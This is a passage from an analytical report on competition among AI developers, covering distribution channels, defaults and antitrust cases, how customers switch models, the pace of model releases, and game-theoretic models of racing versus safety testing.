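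| Developers' own apps | The developer, within the app stores' rules | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Search engines and browsers | Google, Apple, Microsoft | Gemini in Google Search and Chrome |
| Phones | Apple, Google, Android phone makers | Gemini on Samsung phones |
| Messaging apps | Meta, Tencent | Meta AI in WhatsApp |
| Office software | Microsoft, Google | Copilot in Word, Gemini in Gmail |
| Cloud marketplaces | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
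| Coding tools | Software companies and model developers | GitHub Copilot, Claude Code |

A developer has the most control in its own app, where it sets the price, sees the conversations and decides when users move to a new model. But Apple and Google, which run the app stores, can take up to 30% of what people pay for subscriptions bought inside an app.

Owners of other channels differ in how much they favour their own models. Microsoft has no leading model, and since September 2025 its office assistant has offered Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's. Google has a strong model and puts it in nearly everything it sells.

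Cloud marketplaces compete mostly on convenience. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost almost the same wherever customers buy them, probably because the developers' contracts require it. A company that buys Claude through Amazon saves little money, but it can use its existing account and billing system. Prices for the same open-weight model, however, vary widely between hosts.

### Defaults and bundles

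A default is what users get if they do nothing. Suppose 40 million people use one company's assistant only because it is the default on their phones. If each user is worth $5 a year to that company, the default position is worth $200 million a year. A rival that earns $2 a year per user could offer only $80 million a year, even if its assistant were better. Paid defaults therefore tend to go to companies that already earn a lot from each user.

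Bundling means selling several products for one price. Until January 2025, businesses that used Google's office software paid about $20 per user per month to add Gemini. Google then included Gemini in its business plans and raised the price of the standard plan by about $2. Customers now pay much less for the assistant, but they pay whether they use it or not, so a rival has to persuade them to pay its full price in addition to what they already pay Google.

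Microsoft added Copilot to its consumer Office subscriptions in the same month and raised their price too. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued the company, alleging that it had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers.

The OECD lists defaults, exclusive distribution and bundling among the main risks to competition in AI applications. It also expects security worries to encourage bundling. As agents get deeper access to a company's systems, the company may prefer to buy AI and cybersecurity from one large supplier.

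Default placement does not guarantee an assistant's success. Copilot comes with Windows, yet it was not among the three most popular assistants in May 2026. ChatGPT led even though OpenAI did not own a phone operating system, a major search engine or an office suite. Default placement probably helps most when the assistant is already about as good as its rivals, as Gemini now is.

### Google's contracts after the search case

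In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine, on which it spent $26.3 billion in 2021. The case began before chatbots were widely used, but they were central to the 2025 hearings on remedies. A Google executive testified that the company had been paying Samsung every month since January to preinstall Gemini, and the government argued that Google was repeating its search strategy.

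Mehta's remedies of September 2025 therefore cover the Gemini app as well as search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for Gemini, and it may not require phone makers to take Gemini in order to get the Play app store. Samsung can accept Google's money and still install ChatGPT. In December 2025 Mehta also limited contracts for default positions to one year.

Google can still pay for placement. Mehta declined to ban payments, partly because phone makers and browser companies such as Mozilla depend on them. Rivals can bid every year, but they have to outbid one of the world's richest companies.

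The remedies also leave Google free to promote Gemini in its own products. Google can put Gemini in Chrome without a contract, and Mehta refused to make it sell the browser. Both sides have appealed, so these rules could still change.

### Gemini inside Siri

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini and would power a more personal version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year.

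Apple pays Google to use Gemini in Siri, but in search Google pays Apple, and pays much more. Google paid about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, because it can sell advertisements next to the results. With Siri, Apple keeps the brand and the relationship with the user, and it said that its AI features would continue to run on its devices and its private cloud system. Google is a supplier, and Apple could later replace Gemini with another model without asking users to change anything.

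OpenAI has a more visible but narrower place on the iPhone. Since December 2024 Siri has been able to pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agrees. xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over this arrangement in August 2025, alleging that it shut out competitors such as Grok.

The Gemini agreement gives Google a role in the main assistants on both iPhones and Android phones, which is a reason for concern even if Apple chose Gemini on merit. Mehta's order focuses on products such as the Gemini app, so it is less clear how far it limits Google from supplying a model that Apple offers under its own name.

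### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has over three billion users, and businesses can connect their own software to it. OpenAI used that connection to offer ChatGPT as a contact, and says more than 50 million people used ChatGPT this way. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the terms to ban general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but a company whose main product was an AI assistant could not use the connection, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app.

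Meta defended the ban by arguing that chatbots put a heavy load on a system it had designed for other purposes, and that people could easily reach them through app stores and websites. Both arguments have some merit, but the ban removed all the large rivals at once, and Meta could have dealt with the load by limiting messages or charging for them.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the case continued. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order similar temporary measures, because rivals could suffer lasting harm before a final decision.

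In March 2026 Meta offered to let rival chatbots back on WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee. TechCrunch reported charges of about 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a 300-token answer costs about 1.2 US cents. Meta's fee for delivering that answer would be several times the price of its tokens. Few free chatbots could afford the fee, so the offer may keep out almost as many rivals as a ban would.

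### SpaceX buys Cursor

A developer that lacks a popular channel can buy one. In April 2026 SpaceX, xAI's parent, obtained an option to buy the company that makes the code editor Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX has since bought the company, and DevOps.com reported in early December that SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build.

Cursor had been a fairly neutral channel, where programmers could choose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI in the same editor. But it depended on suppliers that also sold competing tools, and it had begun to reduce that dependence. Tunguz, in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, describes how Cursor made its own model, Composer, by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

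SpaceX gains a large group of programmers who open the editor every day, along with records of which suggestions they accept. It can also make Grok the default or charge less for it. Removing rival models would be riskier. If half of the subscribers mainly used Claude and 40% of that half left when it was removed, the editor would lose a fifth of its subscribers. SpaceX also earns billions from renting data centres to Anthropic, which gives it another reason to keep Claude available.

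When an AI developer buys a code editor that offers every leading model, rival developers may choose to withdraw their models, which can make the editor less useful. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the code editor Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion.

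Anthropic and OpenAI have less need to buy an editor, because many programmers already use their agents, Claude Code and Codex, directly.

### How often customers change models

Demirer and colleagues studied companies that used models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still sent over 90% of their use to one model and were probably only trying out the others. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a company using several models may still have relied on a single developer.

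Economists call it multi-homing when a customer uses several competing suppliers at once. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models. Fradkin also co-wrote the later Azure study, which replaced this paper.

Newer figures come from Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes requests from apps to hundreds of models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* (2026), the smallest apps mostly used a single model in May 2026, while most apps with at least a million requests used 11 or more models.

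Because of this difference in size, how loyal customers appear to be to one model can depend on whether one counts apps or tokens. Suppose 1,000 small apps use a million tokens each and each sticks to one model, while ten large apps use a billion tokens each and spread them over many models. About 99% of the apps then use a single model, but 91% of the tokens come from apps that use several.

Customers also switch to newer models quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of about six weeks in November 2026, and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. If use of a model halves every six weeks, about 5% of it is left after six months.

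Developers can gain and lose customers quickly on a gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reports that DeepSeek went from under 1% of tokens in April to second place in July, behind Anthropic. Google's share of tokens for personal assistants fell by more than half in one month, and most of that share went to DeepSeek. A newcomer can also gain customers without a sales force. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reached more than twice the share of teams on its first day in September that any other recent launch had.

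Much of this movement involves low-priced work. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index June 2026* (2026) shows that DeepSeek processed 49% of coding agents' tokens in May but received 4% of the spending. Anthropic processed 28% and received 70%, so its tokens cost about 30 times as much on average. Many customers seem to have given simple tasks to DeepSeek and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered.

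In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) found a similar divide in data from August 2025 to February 2026. When a closed product became 10% more expensive, use of another closed product rose by about 1.3% on average, but use of an open one rose by less than 0.1%. The same pattern held in reverse. Lisk had to group models together because their prices hardly ever changed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Open models have also improved a lot since then. Still, customers did not treat all models as interchangeable, even though switching between them on OpenRouter takes almost no effort.

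### Changing the model and changing the supplier

The findings on concentrated use, multi-homing and short half-lives are compatible. Suppose a company uses Claude Opus 5 for 95% of its work and a cheap model from another developer for the rest. When Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, the company moves that 95% to the new model. The company multi-homes, concentrates its use on one model and has abandoned a model only a few months old, yet Anthropic has not lost any business.

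Sending a request to another model can take one changed line of code, but making the whole application work as well as before usually takes much longer. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application in the past year. Among those:

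- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% needed almost none.
- 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model.

Engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit one model, and a new model may respond to them differently. They also build a harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. Ben Kus, the technology chief of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that the harness now affects results more than the choice among the best models. Training a model further on a company's own data adds more work. PayPal decided to do less of this training, partly because it had to repeat it for every new model.

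Changing suppliers can take even more work. A company may have to approve the new supplier's security, sign a contract, retrain staff and give new agents access to its files. Consumers have a smaller version of the same problem, since a chatbot with a record of their past conversations is more useful than one without.

Developers have lowered some of these barriers. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, also works with OpenAI's and Google's products, so a company can often keep its connections when it changes models. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) reports F5's finding that organisations use seven AI models on average and that 52% combine several. F5 sells software for managing AI model traffic and stands to gain from the trend, but its finding is consistent with Vercel's figures for large apps.

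Some customers do switch developers completely. Tunguz quotes the founder of Lindy, which makes AI assistants, as saying that the company moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek and saved millions of dollars. Lindy controls its own application, so its engineers could make the change once for all users. A company whose employees each work in Claude Code would find switching harder.

If a developer delays a release to test a model further, its traffic on gateways could move to a rival within weeks. Subscribers and companies with agents built into their work are more likely to wait, so a short delay may lose the developer less business than a model's half-life suggests.

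### The strongest models for chosen partners

A developer may at first give its best model only to chosen partners, so other customers cannot buy it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave access to partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

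The safety argument for giving defenders early access to a model is that they need time to repair the flaws it helps them find. Attackers can use the same model to find those flaws. If repairs take eight weeks and everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have up to eight weeks to exploit the flaws. If defenders get it twelve weeks early, they can repair many of the flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them.

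There is good reason to give early access to the companies whose software most people use, but these are mostly large incumbents. The OECD warns that selective access can favour such companies in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance, and it cites Mythos as an example. Anthropic's partners came from all four industries. A small security company without access to Mythos had to compete with CrowdStrike, which had it. The OECD also thinks early partnerships can create hidden switching costs, because a partner that organises its work around one model has a reason to stay with it.

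The OECD does not estimate how much harm this has done. The advantage in general ability probably did not last long, since Claude Fable 5 was near the top of the public rankings by July. Anthropic now reserves only the less restrained Mythos version for vetted organisations. That affects fewer businesses than withholding the whole model would, but it still matters to a small laboratory that has not been vetted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets individuals and companies apply to have their identity checked. An open application process is fairer to small companies than a list of partners, as long as the developer decides quickly and publishes its criteria.

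Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to judge. It topped Artificial Analysis's index while only selected users had access. A limited release can reduce misuse, but it can also let a developer advertise a lead before it has enough chips to serve everyone, or reward important customers with early access. Any of these motives can lead to the same release, so outsiders cannot tell from the restriction alone how much of it is for safety.

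## How fast new models are released

In 2026, Anthropic has replaced its Opus model about every eight weeks, and OpenAI has replaced its best model equally often. A year earlier, both took about twelve weeks. Many published counts show a much steeper acceleration because they combine several companies' releases and include new product lines as well as new versions.

### Counting releases

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models released from March 2023 to mid-July 2026 by seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI and xAI. Models launched together count as one release.

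| Year | Releases | Average gap, all seven | Anthropic's gap | OpenAI's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 38 days | – | – |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 116 days | 103 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 55 days | 52 days |
| 2026, to 16 July | 23 | 8 days | 29 days | 35 days |

New models can come out more often without any company releasing them faster, because more companies can start releasing models. If one developer releases a model every 56 days and six others start doing the same, a new model comes out every 56/7 = 8 days on average.

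Segreto thinks this effect explains much of the market's short gap. It explains why the gap is 8 days when no single developer releases nearly that often, but it explains little of the change since 2024. In that year the average gap was about 110 days for the two leaders and 29 days for the whole market, so it would have taken 110/29 = 3.8 developers working at the leaders' pace to produce all the releases. The same calculation gives 3.8 for 2025 and 4.0 for 2026, so the market sped up mainly because individual companies released more often.

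Segreto's count has at least one error. It shows no frontier language model from Meta in the fifteen months after April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Spark 1.1 in July.

Other counting rules give very different results. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, counted all models from major laboratories and found about 20 releases a month, with no upward trend between November 2025 and August 2026. 新智元 (2026), in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, counted 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026, an average of one every 19 days. Including at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers reduced the average to about one every six days.

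The measured time between releases also depends on which date counts as the release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It gave selected users the model's successor 64 days later, on 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The general release began on 9 July, 77 days after the release of GPT-5.5.

Releases became even more frequent in the autumn. Between 1 September and 18 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched 15 general-purpose models or model families, five each. That is about one launch every five days.

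### New versions and new product lines

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the company's launch dates since March, and Epoch AI's list supplies the earlier ones. For OpenAI, the dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), Epoch AI and, for the autumn, endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions. The average gap for 2026 depends heavily on which models count:

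| What counts as a release | Launches in 2026 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: every Claude model on general sale | 12 | 25 days |
| Anthropic: Opus and Fable | 8 | 40 days |
| Anthropic: Opus only | 5 | 57 days |
| OpenAI: best model, plus separate launches of other GPT-6 models | 9 | 36 days |
| OpenAI: best model only | 6 | 57 days |

Anthropic released more kinds of model in 2026, but it did not replace Opus any faster. Opus was its top line until June, when it launched the more expensive Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as a workhorse for everyday use. Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 came out on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, 57 and 60 days apart. 新智元 found that over roughly the same months, the average gap between all Anthropic's flagship releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

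Over a longer period, Opus releases did become more frequent. The three gaps between releases from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 averaged 86 days, and the four since then have averaged 57. The average gap between OpenAI's main reasoning models fell by almost the same amount, from 83 days between o1 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 57 days after that.

Anthropic released models more often in 2026, partly because it added new products and partly because it replaced existing ones faster. It launched models on six dates in 2025 and on twelve in the first 313 days of 2026, an annual rate of 14. Without the three Fable launches, the rate would be about 10.5, so Fable accounts for a little under half of the increase and the older Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines account for the rest.

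Forecasts that extend the market-wide trend give little information about how often any one company will release models. If Segreto's trend continues, the market will reach one flagship release a day around 2029 or 2030. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted that it would reach that rate early in 2027. Thirty developers could reach it by each releasing one model a month.

### How long a model stays the best

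A model's time in first place is a better measure of how soon its developer needs to replace it. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to count the days between the release of each top-scoring model and the release of the model that beat it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median for the 17 leaders after GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

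These durations are less certain than they look because any increase in score counts as a new lead, even one well within the margin of error. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks. In its July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In data from September, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, which meant that GPT-5.5 Pro's lead had lasted 47 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the shorter leads as a sign of much fiercer competition. But developers often overtake their own models, as they do in the OpenRouter figures. In the September data, the top-scoring model changed twelve times between September 2024 and June 2026, and seven of those times one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI had the top-scoring model on all but 39 of the 635 days between the releases of o1-mini and Fable 5.

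That record probably overstates OpenAI's advantage. Several of its first-place models were "Pro" versions, which use much more computing power on each answer, and some of its leads were tiny. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed first place by 0.1 points in February 2026. OpenAI may also have replaced its models quickly because rivals were close.

### Rivalry and the first week of September

A delay uses up a larger share of a short lead than of a long one. If a rival will overtake a new model on a fixed date, postponing the release by two weeks uses up 4% of a 352-day lead but 29% of a seven-week lead.

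Customers and investors can add to the pressure. Segreto argues that a developer that slows down loses API revenue to rivals within a quarter, but gives no figures. Customers on Vercel's gateway switch models quickly, which suggests that some spending could move that fast. The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* said that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' release pace before September 2026, yet its share of business spending on APIs rose that year.

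Four developers released models within three days in the first week of September, which looks like a result of their rivalry. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. 钛媒体 reported in *模型发布当天就过时* that in one case a rival overtook a new model in only five hours.

IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, gives several explanations for the close timing of model releases. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, said the timing was no coincidence. Noah Faro of the finance start-up Farsight said companies could anticipate one another's launches because they rent from the same few cloud suppliers, which lets them watch how much capacity is available, and because news travels fast within the industry. The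 article also says that competition was especially intense between Anthropic and OpenAI because both were preparing to go public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that everyone was speeding up but attributed part of this to people returning from their summer holidays.

The releases may also have clustered by chance. If flagships came out at random at Segreto's average of one every 8 days, about one three-day period in 1,600 would contain four or more. At Tunguz's rate of 20 models a month, about one in seven would. Segreto's rate is too low for this comparison because releases had sped up by September and Gemini 3.8 Flash might not count as a flagship. Tunguz's is too high because it includes many minor models. The cluster was probably more than luck, but it is weak evidence that any company changed its release date because of a rival.

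An earlier cluster of releases resulted from government intervention instead. The newsletter codingwithroby lists five major models that became available between 1 and 16 July. One was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn in June after the US government put export controls on it. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose general release followed a government review. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* said that the main question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. When a government holds back several models and then clears them within days of each other, the releases bunch together even if the companies aren't responding to one another.

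### Smaller steps and faster research

Developers can also release more often by making each release smaller. Faro points out that most of the September models were point releases, which improve an existing model instead of starting from scratch. A company can pretrain one large model, put it through several rounds of cheaper further training and sell the result of each round. Segreto notes that developers can move from rare flagships to frequent point releases only once, so this change cannot keep halving the time between releases.

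Epoch AI's scores make it possible to check whether the steps have become smaller. The table follows Opus from Opus 4 to Opus 5, and OpenAI's main reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Models and period | Average gap | Average gain per release | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, May 2025 to February 2026 | 86 days | 4.0 points | 17 points |
| Opus, February to July 2026 | 56 days | 2.2 points | 14 points |
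| OpenAI, December 2024 to February 2026 | 83 days | 2.7 points | 12 points |
| OpenAI, February to July 2026 | 51 days | 1.6 points | 11 points |

Anthropic and OpenAI released new versions more often, but each version improved less, so progress per year hardly changed. The scores have margins of error of about two or three points, so the exact gains are uncertain. Epoch AI's wider data is consistent with this. The best score on the index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the two companies more than halved the time between their releases.

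Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The researchers also tested whether frequent releases were making progress look faster than it was, and they still found a speedup.

Smaller steps are only part of the explanation. Fable 5 helped raise Anthropic's best public score by 7.5 points in the four months to June 2026, a much faster rate than for Opus alone. The table also ends before the autumn, when some gains were very large. On ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the best model scored 0.37% in March, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

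新智元 attributes the faster releases to AI-assisted research. It cites an Anthropic report that Claude could lead under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. This may help explain the faster releases in the autumn, and it fits METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It cannot explain much of the earlier change, because Anthropic's average gap between releases had already fallen from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025, before Claude could lead 1% of the work.

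Smaller improvements per release and additional products explain most of the acceleration up to the summer of 2026. Rivalry may have contributed to both, since a developer that fears losing first place has a reason to sell each improvement as soon as it is ready. Release dates alone cannot show how strong that motive was.

### Use before public release

Companies and their partners often use a model before the public can. Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview when the company announced it on 7 April 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic called its most capable model open to all customers, followed 63 days later.

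Public release dates therefore understate a developer's progress, but not always its pace. If every model spends two months in private use, each release is delayed by two months and the gaps between releases stay the same. The gaps become misleading when the private period changes. Suppose a developer finishes two models 40 days apart, then releases the first after two weeks and the second after six. The public sees a gap of 68 days and may conclude that the developer has slowed down. Counts of public releases also omit models that never go on sale, such as Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which is listed as unreleased in Epoch AI's data.

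## What game theory says about rivalry and safety

A developer that could lose first place within weeks has a reason to test its next model less. The strength of that reason depends on what its rivals do, and they face the same decision. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Most researchers who have modelled AI races find that rivalry can make every firm less careful than the firms themselves would like. They disagree about whether having more competitors, or better information about them, makes the problem worse.

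### A payoff table and what it leaves out

Suppose developers A and B are each about to finish a model, and each can either test it fully or release it early. The table gives A's profit first and B's second, in billions of dollars.

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A earns 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing. If B releases early, A earns 2 by also releasing early and 1 by testing. A does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release early and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

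*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a similar table for two actors racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The essay then argues that the table is wrong because racing increases the danger to the racer too, the winner may gain less than supporters of racing expect, and one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

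If a developer that releases early while its rival tests earns 2.5 instead of 4 in the table, its best reply to caution becomes caution. Its best reply to an early release is still an early release, so there are now two stable outcomes: both developers test, or both release early. Each developer's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. This one change turns the game into what game theorists call a stag hunt, which is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because a developer that trusts its rival to test has no reason to release early.

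The table also describes a single decision, while developers release models every few weeks. Suppose both developers test until one releases early, and both release early in every round after that. The first to release early gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 when d is at least one half. Developers that care enough about future rounds can therefore keep testing without a formal agreement. This doesn't work if one release ends the contest for good, because there would be no later rounds in which to lose anything.

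The table doesn't show how likely an accident is, who bears the harm or how long testing takes. Formal models derive the payoffs from assumptions about these things.

### A leader with a rival close behind

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model uses four quantities:

- Capability, c, is a team's skill at building AI.
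- The safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the winning team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- The lead, Δ, is the difference in capability between the best team and the second-best.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

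The team with the highest value of c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of safety precautions, so a less capable team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader chooses safety level s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets s(1 − e) on average. The second team is indifferent when

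s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses exactly this level because it would lose the race with more safety and take an unnecessary risk with less. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, the chance falls to 20%. The second team never builds anything in these examples, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader careless.

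Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, e = 1, two teams | µ = 2, e = 1, five teams | µ = 1, e = 0.5, two teams | µ = 1, e = 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
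| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much capability matters relative to cutting corners in winning the race (µ) and how strongly each team objects to a rival winning (e).

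*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. Revealing capabilities can show rivals that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are nearly level, so they cut safety sharply. In this model, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information unless a small lead is almost certain to decide the race.

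More teams usually mean more danger in the 2013 model, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The formula s = Δ/e describes a single race whose winner keeps the prize for good, but an AI company that loses first place today can regain it within months. The small fall in futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI after the release of Kimi K3 suggests that ordinary releases also do rivals limited harm. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the formula literally to December 2026, when it would predict almost no safety work because the leading developers are so close together. The model fits better if developers expect one of the next systems to settle the contest,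 for example by speeding up its owner's research so much that nobody can catch up.

### Releasing now or testing first

While Armstrong and colleagues study how many precautions firms take, Choi and colleagues study when firms release a model. Their game has two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its model in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing an unsafe model causes harm D to society, and the firm pays part of that harm, L, as liability. Everyone then knows the model is unsafe, and the firm withdraws it. Tests never fail a safe model, but they may miss an unsafe one.

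If the first firm to release has a safe model and a rival arrives in the second period, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half. This first-mover advantage may arise because users have built the first model into their work and its developer has improved it with their data.

An example shows how this can produce the payoff table. Suppose a sole seller earns $1 billion per period from a safe model, the chance that a model is unsafe is 10%, and the liability is $10 billion. Releasing an untested model earns 0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion in the first period, an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose too that tests catch every unsafe model, that the two firms' risks are independent, and that both periods count equally. Two firms that release together split both the market and the liability. The expected profits, in millions of dollars per firm, are:

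| Outcome | First mover keeps 60% | First mover keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 495 | 495 |
| Both release at once | 445 | 445 |
| Only one releases at once: its profit | 476 | 557 |
| Only one releases at once: the other's profit | 414 | 333 |

When the first mover keeps 70%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that releases at once earns 557 instead of 495 if its rival tests, and 445 instead of 333 if the rival doesn't. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because both firms release early although they would jointly earn more by waiting.

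At 60% the game is a stag hunt. A firm prefers to test if its rival tests, but to release if its rival releases. In the bad outcome, each firm releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

Whether the firms race depends on how the gain from being first compares with the expected loss. The gain is the chance that both models are safe, multiplied by the extra market share, k − ½. With k = 70%, the gain is 0.81 × 0.2 of the market, or $162 million, which is more than the $100 million expected loss, so both firms race. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, they may race or wait, because firms that release together share the loss. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. In this example, a race becomes possible when the first mover keeps about 56% of the market and certain at about 62%.

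Similar models increase the danger of a race. If all developers use the same methods, their models are more likely to be safe or unsafe together. A firm is then more likely to face a safe competitor in the second period and has more to gain by getting there first. This effect is small when the risk is low. In the example, perfect correlation lowers the share at which a race is certain only from 62% to 61%. If the chance of an unsafe model were 50% and the liability $1.2 billion, the expected loss would be the same as in the example, but perfect correlation would lower that share from 90% to 70%.

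Correlation can also make firms wait too long. If two models are very similar, one firm can let the other release first and learn from the result whether its own model is safe. The firm that releases first bears the loss if its model is unsafe. When tests are poor and releasing a model is the best way to learn, both firms may hold back even though they would jointly profit from trying the technology right away.

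Choi and colleagues find three regimes when the liability equals one period's profit. Suppose the first mover keeps 75% of the market:

- If the chance of an unsafe model is between 50% and 60%, a race to the bottom can occur.
- Between 60% and about 73%, firms may wait for each other to experiment.
- Above 73%, nobody releases an untested model, whether the firms compete or coordinate.

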